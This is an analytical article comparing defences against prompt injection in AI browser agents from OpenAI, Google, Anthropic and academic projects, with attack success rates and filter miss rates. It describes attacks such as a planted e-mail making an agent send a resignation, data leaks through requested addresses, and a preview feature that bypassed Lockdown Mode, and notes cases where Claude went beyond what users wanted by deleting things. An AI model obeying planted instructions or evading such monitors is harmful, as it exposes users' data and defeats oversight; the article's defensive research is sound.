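Checking addresses doesn't stop attacks that don't need to leak data. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one, found by a language model that OpenAI trained to find attacks on its browser agent. A planted e-mail got the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply.

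The guarantee still allows small leaks, because an attacker with several pages in the crawler's records can learn something about the user from which one the agent opens. A choice among N pages reveals at most log₂ N bits, so two pages are enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A single bit is too small to carry an instruction, which is why FIDES could let one through, but it can reveal a secret such as whether someone is pregnant. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem, and suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. That would limit how much an attacker can learn but wouldn't prevent a one-bit leak.

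The blog's author also worries that OpenAI's own developers won't apply the check everywhere. Server logs in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) provide some evidence of this, or at least of some kind of gap. They show that on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's post, ChatGPT's browsing tool requested an address containing personal data.

### Coverage, false alarms and attack rates

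The check should do little to limit an agent that reads published pages, but it is less suited to pages that a site creates on request. For example, a hotel site may put the city and dates of a search into the address, and the crawler has probably never encountered that combination. The search sends the user's plans to a third party, so the check cannot distinguish it from a leak. A site list would allow the search if it included the hotel site. As with site lists, a refusal matters most when no other source will do, as when the agent looks up the status of the user's parcel.

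Whether the check produces fewer false alarms than a site list therefore depends on what people use the agent for. Neither OpenAI's posts nor Embrace The Red's account of the paper gives the share of addresses that match or the share of warnings that are false alarms.

ChatGPT's search results give some indication of how much of the web OpenAI's crawler covers. Search Engine Journal reports on 1,249 ChatGPT answers that Resoneo, a French search consultancy, captured in July 2026. In the free-account data, OpenAI's own index supplied most of the search results, including pages from hundreds of outlets that had no content deal with the company. But Resoneo didn't establish that the address check uses the same index. The sample also contains none of the addresses that an agent puts together itself, because any page that turns up in search results is already in some index.

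The evidence on attacks is also thin. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model does not comply, and that the check handles the rare cases in which it does. It gives no rate for either. Its only figure is for a fake e-mail about employee records that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing. Little can be learned from the success rate of a single text. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of agents with secrets to protect, found that success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording, and that trying three wordings of one known trick worked about 96% of the time.

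*The Framing Gap* also reports the closest thing to an outside test. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 attempts, while the base model, reached through OpenAI's programming interface, leaked up to 100% of the time. If the attempts were independent, zero in 48 is compatible with a true leak rate of about 6%. More importantly, the researchers looked for the secret in ChatGPT's replies and not in the addresses it requested, so the result can't be credited to the address check.

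### Lockdown Mode

The address check allows live requests to any page the crawler has recorded. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached copies of pages, saved earlier, so no live request leaves the company's network. This fixes the small weakness in the address check, because an attacker never learns which copy the agent read.

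OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026 for organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and blocks network access for programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, notes that shopping agents don't work on personal accounts either. Users can still upload files and generate images. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings, including a list of permitted domains.

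Ordinary code switches these features off, so no text on a web page can make the model switch them back on. Willison sees this as the mode's main strength, because a devious enough attack could subvert a defence that relied on a language model's judgement. Two months before the announcement, OpenAI had written that prompt injection makes such deterministic guarantees difficult and is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Lockdown Mode makes data theft harder by removing the tools that could send the data, but an instruction planted in an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

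How much usefulness Lockdown Mode removes depends on whether someone uses ChatGPT as an assistant or as an agent. A lawyer who uploads a confidential contract and wants a summary loses almost nothing. This supports Willison's view that the routes out are the part of the trifecta that can be restricted with the least loss. An agent, however, works by clicking, typing and opening pages, and these actions are also routes out for data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026), the mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful. OpenAI publishes no completion rates for the mode, but an agent plainly can't buy a kettle in it. Looking up a gym timetable may still work if there is a cached copy, though the copy may be out of date.

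### Grading actions by who can see them

In workplaces that manage their own accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, because some work depends on these apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises them to consider whether they trust an app and who could see the side effects of an action.

| What the agent does | OpenAI's grade | OpenAI's advice |
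|---|---|---|
| Reads or writes in an untrusted app | High risk | Not recommended |
| Writes in a trusted app, where outsiders might see the result | High risk | Not recommended |
| Writes in a trusted app, where only trusted people see the result | Medium risk | Enable only if confident about who can see it |
| Reads in a trusted app | Medium risk | Use with caution: safer than writing, but it can supply data worth stealing |
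| Searches an index that administrators manage | Medium risk | Use with caution: fewer requests go out, but it can still expose sensitive information |

This graded trust is more precise than approving whole apps. For example, an agent could add a note to a private document but not comment on a public software project, where an attacker could read the comment.

Applying the grades takes some knowledge of each app. For example, if an agent invites a guest to an event on a private calendar, the calendar may e-mail the details to a stranger. The grades also cover only leaks. Deleting a shared folder counts as medium risk, however much damage it does, because only trusted colleagues see the result.

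### An exit that was not on the list

For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode is mostly a list of features to turn off, so it has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. This weakness showed in 2026, when researchers at the security company Check Point used a feature for previewing web code to get chat messages out of ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode on. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this feature was missing from the published list of what the mode restricts. OpenAI had added the feature the same month it announced the mode. OpenAI fixed the flaw by 18 September, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November, with no reports of attacks on customers.

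According to Brinsa, Check Point demonstrated messages leaking from one desktop app and said the flaw could have exposed whole chat histories. A TechRadar headline went further, saying the researchers had gained access to an entire chat history. The case shows that switching features off reliably is not enough if OpenAI has to remember every feature that needs switching off. A deny-by-default version would have kept the preview off until somebody had checked it. The case doesn't show how often Lockdown Mode fails, and OpenAI has published no attack success rate for it.

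### Who the strict setting is for

OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says that most users don't need it. For other users, OpenAI labels some features that use the network "Elevated Risk", and plans to remove each label once it considers the defences good enough.

Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attacker. This seems right, given the known hole in the address check and the February server logs. Still, someone who keeps nothing sensitive in ChatGPT has little reason to turn on Lockdown Mode, since they would give up the agent to prevent a theft that would hardly matter. But many people outside OpenAI's target group have medical or financial details in their conversations, and without published attack rates they can't judge whether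 the default is safe enough. OpenAI's help page now calls prompt injection "a known security risk", though The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted an earlier version as saying that it "is not currently a major risk".

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. They could discuss a contract with it on and book a train in another chat with it off, to keep the contract out of the chat with live web access. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so if memory is on, details from the contract chat could still turn up in the one that books the train.

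## Chrome: a new list of permitted sites for each task

OpenAI's address check and Lockdown Mode apply the same rules whatever the user has asked for. Google's Chrome browser instead makes a new list of permitted sites for each task its Gemini-based agent performs, so the agent might have access to a grocer's site during one task but not the next. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, seven weeks before the agent launched.

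Google calls these lists Agent Origin Sets. The planner, the model that reads pages and picks the next step, proposes origins. A separate component, the gating function, decides which of them are relevant to the user's request and sorts those into read-only origins, where the agent can only read pages, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. The gating function receives no web content, so text planted on a page can't reach it directly.

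### From a recipe to a shopping basket

Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a basket on another. For a soup recipe, the full design would work roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes the recipe site and the user's grocer. The gate makes the recipe site read-only and the grocer read-writable.
2. The recipe page contains an advertisement in an iframe, a frame that shows content from elsewhere. The advertiser's origin is in neither set, so Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the planner. The user still sees the advertisement.
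3. The planner reads the ingredients and adds them to the basket.
4. The grocer has no smoked paprika, so the planner proposes a spice shop. The gate checks whether the shop is relevant to the request, and Chrome opens it only after the gate has approved it.
5. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to finish the purchase.

If a comment under the recipe led the planner to try to open the user's webmail, the gate should block the request, since e-mail has nothing to do with buying soup ingredients. But the planner still reads the comment, because it comes from the recipe site's own origin. If the comment led the agent to add a gift card to the basket, the agent wouldn't need access to any new origin.

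Chrome also checks new origins when a page automatically redirects the browser to them, which addresses a weakness OpenAI saw in site lists.

Having two sets limits where the agent can carry data. It can take ingredients from the recipe site to the grocer, but it can't post the user's delivery address in the recipe's comments. If a task uses eight origins, data can move between them by seven routes when the agent can write to only one origin, and by 56 when it can write to all eight.

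The split may also hinder the agent. Many pages show a timetable or price only after a click, and the agent can't click on a read-only origin. The gate would have to grant write access just to let the agent read such a page.

### The other checks

A second Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action that the planner proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content, and it approves or vetoes the action. After a veto, the planner can try something else, and after repeated vetoes it can hand control back to the user. Parker claims that the web can't poison the critic directly. Planted text could still affect the critic indirectly, because the planner may have read that text before proposing the actions that the critic checks.

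When the planner writes a web address itself, Chrome accepts only known public addresses, much as OpenAI's Safe Url does. Chrome also scans each page for planted instructions while the planner works.

The user has to confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome looks up in a fixed list, and before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. The wording is cautious because software has to detect which actions are consequential, and it can make mistakes.

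### What Google has shipped

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill out tedious forms, and a Google director suggested using it to compare prices on airline and hotel sites for a family trip.

The agent has since gained users and access. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reported in July that Google's Spark assistant could, with permission, use a person's signed-in accounts through the browser. Auto browse reached Android phones in the US in August and was also available in India by October. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that auto browse could build grocery orders there but needed approval for sensitive actions.

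Parker wrote that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because it was hard to get the balance right before seeing how people's tasks interacted with the restrictions. With only that set, either the agent can also write to the recipe site, or it can read the site even though the site isn't on any list. Parker doesn't say which of these Chrome does.

There is no public evidence that Google has since added the read-only set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) lists auto browse's main defences as the critic, a limit to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", a work log that the user can watch, and human approval for high-stakes actions. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains switches for confirming an agent's moves to new origins. One of them turns on a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome sends the move to a server for validation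 but only logs the result. Google has therefore written code for the gate, but the switches don't establish which settings users have.

Google tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and tracks how often attacks succeed. It has published neither those rates nor the share of legitimate sites that the gate blocks, so outsiders can't tell how much security the list adds or how many tasks it disrupts.

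### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

The best outside evidence on Chrome comes from *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), which assumes that prompt injection will sometimes work and examines what browsers would then allow. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner set up test pages, some with frames from a different origin, and manually gave the agents in seven browsers the same series of requests. They checked, for example, whether an agent's summary of a page included text from an embedded frame and whether the agent would type into a form.

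| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
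| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the seven browsers had agents that could type into pages, and only those four agents read frames from other origins. No browser had both a capable agent and the filtering that Parker had described. Chrome's result is what one would expect from a version without a read-only set.

To steal data from another site's frame, an attacker needs a working prompt injection as well as an agent that can read the frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only in ChatGPT Atlas. The models in the other three browsers did not follow the researchers' simple planted instructions, though a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Most sites with private data don't let other sites embed them, so the greater danger is that an attacker could use an advertisement to steal data from the page around it.

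The agents in Chrome, Atlas and Comet also carried information from earlier chats into later ones. A new list for each task gives less protection if the agent still has private data from the previous task, and Parker doesn't describe how the origin sets handle that data.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to a later University of Washington press release, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. Kohlbrenner said in the release that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", and the paper recommends that users avoid them for now.

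### SOPGuard: asking before data crosses

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had already recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a system that does this, SOPGuard, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). SOPGuard asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page on another, but it doesn't limit which sites the agent can visit.

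They also built a test, SOPBench, to measure how often agents leak data this way. The agent first does a task on a page with private data, such as a pharmacy account. It then does a second task on another site, such as Reddit, where an attacker has planted text asking for that data. The data pages come in ten categories and the destinations in five, which makes 50 combinations. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

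Wang and colleagues tested five agents and browsers, but not Chrome. They had to test commercial browsers manually, so they ran each combination only three times on those browsers. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of its 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked it to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, depending on the data. When another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, the leak rate rose to between 31% and 73%.

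A second part of the test had no attacker. The user asked the agent to summarize a whole page, including an embedded frame, and write the summary into a box on the page. BrowserOS leaked the frame's content every time, but this is almost inevitable because the request covers everything on the page. When the agent visited two separate pages with no planted text, it leaked nothing.

SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent summarises or combines data, the model identifies which earlier pieces it used, and the result inherits their labels. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, the user has to approve or deny the action. A simpler system could label everything the agent writes with every origin visited so far, but this would cause many false alarms.

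SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to zero and barely changed scores on ordinary tasks. BrowserOS, running OpenAI's o3, scored 27.2% with SOPGuard and 27.8% without it on Mind2Web, 41.2% and 40.0% on a hard version of WebArena, and 52.8% and 53.4% on REAL, a set of simulated websites. SOPGuard made runs 2% to 6% slower.

Wang and colleagues report zero violations partly because they count any transfer the user approves as authorised, even if an attacker caused it. They also don't report how many prompts a user would see. In the recipe task, the ingredients come from a different origin than the grocer's search box, so an agent that searched for twelve ingredients one by one could trigger twelve prompts for harmless transfers. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a rival system, objects that some transfers between origins are safe while some within a single origin are not.

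Relying on the model to assign labels is also a weakness because, unlike Google's gate, the model has already read the planted text by then. GPT-5.4 and o3 labelled data accurately, scoring at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true origins, even with data from ten sites. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to make the model assign the wrong labels. Handwritten attacks had almost no effect, and optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly after many more tries.

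They also tested five detectors that look for planted text, as Chrome's scanner does. None was reliable on both poisoned and clean pages. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of poisoned pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site.

### CELLMATE: choosing from the site's own map

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also chooses permissions for each task, but in much finer detail than Google does. It criticises Agent Origin Sets as coarse, because an agent that can write to a shop's site can do anything there, from adding soup to the basket to changing the delivery address.

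The system checks the browser's requests to websites rather than the agent's clicks. A request to the URL a shop uses to take orders means that someone is placing an order, but the position of a click on the screen isn't enough to tell what the click does. Checking requests also catches indirect routes to a site. In an early experiment, an agent barred from going straight to a site reached it through a search engine.

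CELLMATE needs each website to supply an agent sitemap, which lists the site's requests and what they do, such as "view cart" or "place order". The site or another trusted party also writes a set of permissions, for example to place an order up to a chosen amount. Before the task starts, a language model is given only the user's request and names the sites involved. It then picks the smallest set of permissions the task needs on each site. The user confirms the choice once, and CELLMATE blocks everything else. It can also count requests, so an agent allowed to place one order of up to $50 can't place two orders of $49 each.

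When a request named one to three sites, the language models identified the right ones in 93% to 100% of cases. Across 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, GPT-5.1 chose exactly the right permissions in 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 99%. When the models made mistakes, they sometimes granted too many permissions and sometimes too few. One confused a wishlist with a shopping basket, and another omitted the edit permission needed to rename a list. On retail tasks with a spending limit or similar condition, the models got both the permissions and the numbers right in 81% to 97% of cases.

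A selector that is right 98% of the time for one site would be right for every site in a three-site task about 94% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. A fixed list with 90% coverage permits 73% of such tasks. But this comparison overstates CELLMATE's advantage, because its users have to name the sites. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "purchase a coffee maker", a request where an agent could save the user the trouble of finding a shop.

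To test security, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They wrote scripts for all 12 of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, and ran them while CELLMATE allowed only the actions that two harmless tasks required. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, each of which needed an action outside the permitted set. The test therefore shows that the blocking works, but it doesn't measure how many attacks could succeed with permitted actions. For instance, an agent allowed to comment on GitLab can still post a secret in a comment.

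Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent completes under CELLMATE. They found a modest delay, with pages loading 7% to 15% slower depending on the size of the sitemap. The greater obstacle is that somebody has to write the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations. Where a sitemap is incomplete, the agent has only its usual protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach burdens web developers and works only if the policies are correct. A small gym is unlikely to publish a map of its booking system for other companies' agents, even though website owners have a reason to protect their users.

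### Relevance and trust

In AssistantBench's gym task, the agent learns which websites it needs only from a map search. CELLMATE would need the user to name the gyms in advance, but Google's gate can approve each gym's site when the planner proposes it, because the site is plainly relevant to a search for gym classes. The user's bank and webmail stay off the list throughout. In principle, this keeps an attacker away from the accounts most worth attacking and still lets the agent use most of the open web.

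But a relevant site can still be malicious. Someone could set up a page for a fake gym, and a gate with no access to web content would probably allow it. The site couldn't get at the user's e-mail, but it might get whatever information the agent had already collected, such as the user's address or working hours.

SOPBench suggests that this gap matters, because in all of its attacks the leak goes to a site that the user had asked the agent to use. If both tasks ran in one Chrome session, the gate could reasonably permit both sites, and the origin sets would then allow the transfer. SOPGuard would detect it, but would also interrupt the soup shopping.

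A rough calculation shows how much depends on where attacks go. Suppose planted text takes over the planner in 20% of attempts, half of the attacks need a site outside the permitted set, and the gate wrongly admits 5% of those sites. The overall success rate is then

0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 10.5%

Even a perfect gate would lower this only to 10%, because it would not stop the half that stay on permitted sites. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the critic and the confirmations. An adaptive attacker would also shift towards attacks that need no new site.

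An automatically chosen list therefore moves some of the risk to the component that chooses it. This is still a good tradeoff for open-ended tasks, since the gate has a narrower role than the planner and attackers can't write to it directly. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner are right that it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well that decision resists malicious input. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often the gate refuses sites a task needs and how often it admits sites an attacker suggested.

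Chrome relies on the critic and, in the end, on the user to stop attacks on permitted sites. Google pays up to $20,000 to researchers who break the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this includes stealing sensitive data "without an effective opportunity for user approval". A theft the user approved when asked would not seem to qualify under that heading, yet Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice warnings.

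## Claude in Chrome: site permissions, then filters on content and actions

If attackers can attack through sites the user has already permitted, a company may gain more from better filters and a model that better resists attacks than from a better allow-list. Anthropic has moved in this direction with its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. In the 2025 pilot, users chose which sites Claude could visit and confirmed risky actions. On most paid plans, the extension now defaults to a mode in which software checks each action and rarely asks the user anything.

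### The case for filters

Suppose a share u of attacks is on sites outside the list. Even a perfectly enforced list lets through the other 1 − u. A filter that misses a share f of attacks, regardless of site, stops more attacks than the list whenever f is smaller than 1 − u. To match a filter that misses 2% of attacks, a list would have to block 98% of them. It is hard to believe a list could do this when so many of the most popular sites carry text written by strangers.

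The filter also leaves every site open, whereas an allow-list that covers 90% of the sites agents need blocks about four in ten tasks that require five sites.

A company can use both an allow-list and a filter. If half of all attacks are on listed sites and the filter misses 2% of attacks, the two together let through 1%. That is half as many as the filter alone, but the user still loses four tasks in ten.

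The weak point in this argument is that f depends on the attacker. An allow-list blocks an unlisted site whatever the page says, but a filter that misses 2% of this year's attacks may miss many more of next year's. A low miss rate is therefore convincing only if testers tried hard to beat the filter.

### The permissions that remain

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In automatic mode, software reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. In the third mode, Claude acts without asking and without this review.

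In manual mode in the extension's older side panel, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites but has to ask before visiting others. This is an allow-list for a single task, like Google's, except that a person approves it. The newer panel runs on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and has no such plan. Instead, Claude asks about each action, and the user can allow it once or allow everything on that website.

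Even with permission for a website, Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants another service access. The guide also lists things Claude may not do in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, deleting files permanently and carrying out instructions it finds in e-mails or web pages. Under those rules Claude could compare kettles but not buy one, and it couldn't do the errands in Maria's e-mail. The extension's Chrome Web Store page contradicts the guide on purchases, saying that Claude asks before making them.

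Anthropic blocks a few categories of site for everyone. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and says Claude asks before opening a financial site. The pilot blocked financial services outright, so Anthropic has since relaxed this rule.

Administrators can add their own allow-lists and blocklists, and Anthropic advises them to start with a restrictive list and expand it. For organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. Even after an administrator turns it on, it can't open any site until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default.

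Anthropic gives individuals similar advice on its safety page: "Avoid unfamiliar websites or those containing user-generated content from unknown sources." It also advises against using the extension for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive data. Someone who followed this advice would keep Claude away from gym timetables and customer reviews on the open web, and from most of their own important accounts. The page quotes test results for Opus 4.8, an older model, so the advice may be more cautious than Anthropic now thinks necessary. Still, Anthropic doesn't yet tell people to rely on the filters instead of their own judgement about sites.

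### How auto mode works

The automatic mode, or auto mode, began in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Faced with the kettle review that asks for the buyer's postcode, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before Claude reads the page, a filter called a probe scans it. If the review looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning that tells Claude to distrust it and keep to the user's request.
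2. Claude falls for the review anyway and proposes to open an address with the postcode in it.
3. A second model, the classifier, compares this action with what the user asked for. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and may let the action through.
5. If the action stays blocked, Claude gets the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

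In Claude Code, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out files, web pages and Claude's explanations, so planted text can't reach the classifier directly and Claude's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Google's critic in Chrome relies on much the same idea.

The browser version may be less well protected. According to the safety page, its automated check has access to the latest screenshot, which could contain the planted review. If both layers process the same text, one well-worded attack might get past both. That would weaken Anthropic's claim that an attacker must defeat each layer independently.

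Neither layer does much against a fake review that merely steers Claude to a worse kettle, since recommending one isn't a suspicious action.

Claude Code's auto mode includes a kind of allow-list. Organisations can list the code repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the auto mode classifier stops blocking routine internal work. The agent can still reach domains that aren't on the list, but the classifier is more likely to treat data sent to them as a leak.

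### How often the filter is wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on Claude Code, using its own employees' work and a set of synthetic thefts.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, in 52 real cases where Claude overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks to about a twentieth but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions.

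The 17% figure is for cases where Claude went further than its user wanted with no attacker involved, such as by deleting things the user meant to keep. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 5.7% figure is for cases more like the kettle review.

Other tests have given very different miss rates, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were tested. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage software systems. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in that test. Many of those were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check.

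At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a job with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if the blocks are independent. But Claude usually only has to try again after a false block, whereas a gap in an allow-list can end the task.

### How carefully people approve

Auto mode replaces a person who approves actions, so its errors should be compared with that person's. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests when Anthropic built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

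Most approval requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one approval request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline supports OpenAI's argument that frequent warnings train people to click through them.

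The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for auto mode as the default. But neither fact easily explains such a large gap.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it looks unsafe, but they do seem to read it. The older side panel's list of websites therefore seems a better use of the user's attention than the newer panel's stream of requests. In manual mode, the newer panel no longer asks users to approve a plan.

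### The unmeasured cost

Anthropic has published no comparison of how many browser tasks Claude completes with auto mode on and off. Its browser tests measure only attacks.

The evidence on usefulness comes from coding. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, but they chose to adopt it and may have differed in other ways. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about one session in ten included a block.

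The 0.4% false-block rate may not carry over to the web. A coding agent does much of its work inside a project that its user controls, which the classifier treats as trusted by default. On the web, nearly every site is outside the trusted area, so the classifier has more chances to misclassify an ordinary form as a leak. The 0.4% rate makes the case for filters plausible, but nobody yet knows how many browser tasks fail because of them.

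### Attack rates from 2025

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the pilot in August 2025. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that attacks then succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. For a separate set of browser-specific attacks, such as malicious code in hidden form fields, new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

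In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The rate was 8.0% without safeguards and 7.6% with the old ones. The old safeguards therefore had almost no effect on these attacks, and most of the improvement came from the new ones.

These figures and the later ones don't form a trend, because the models, the attacks and the number of tries all changed. The attacker got 100 tries in each test environment in November 2025 and ten in July 2026, yet Opus 4.8 without safeguards, at 31.5%, did far worse than Opus 4.5 had. The attacks had presumably improved, since Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as significantly more robust than its predecessors.

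### The browser test of July 2026

The July figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic built 129 environments that it had never used in training and placed attacks by professional testers in them. It chose environments where the model would always read the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The model ran inside Cowork.

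In September, Anthropic reported a similar test with 110 environments for Fable 5.1. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of environments where at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Dashes mark models for which Anthropic gave no result.

| Model | July, no safeguards | July, auto mode | September, no safeguards | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
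| Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% | 2.09% (7) | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0% | 0.28% (2) | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 0% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | – | – | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 2.64% (10) | 0% |

(Anthropic has since released another model, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes, so these are not its newest.)

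Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models, but without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as on the smaller Sonnet 5. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool. The ranking also depends on the setting. In a July test where the models operated a whole computer through its screen, attacks succeeded less often on Mythos 5 (0.82%) than on Sonnet 5 (2.25%).

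The best evidence for the filters comes from the models that were more vulnerable without safeguards. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. For Mythos 5, the number fell from about 383 to zero. Opus 5 also fell to zero, but this is weaker evidence because only about 48 attempts had succeeded without safeguards.

No customer uses Cowork in the "no safeguards" condition, since the probes are always on. The test also leaves out manual mode, which combines the probes with a person, so it can't show how much safer auto mode is than the manual mode it replaces.

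One safety measure made another less effective. When a separate filter flags a request as possibly about hacking or biology, the session switches from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in 11% of the September attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attempts in sessions that stayed on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.9% of the time. The one attack that got past auto mode in September also succeeded after a switch to Opus 4.8, in that case from Fable 5.

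### How much the zero proves

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the July result under that hopeful headline, though it noted that the zero needs auto mode. A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If each environment has the same chance p of letting an attack through, and the environments are independent, the chance of no failures in 129 is (1 − p)^129. This falls to 5% when

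p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

So the true rate could be as high as 2.3% by the usual 95% standard, though it may be far lower.

The 1,290 attempts aren't independent, so calculating the limit from all of them would give a figure that is much too low, 0.23%. Without safeguards, Opus 5's 48 failures were all in 11 environments, where attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time. If the failures had been spread at random, about 40 environments would have had at least one. An attacker who finds a wording that works can therefore reuse it, for example by sending the same e-mail to thousands of people.

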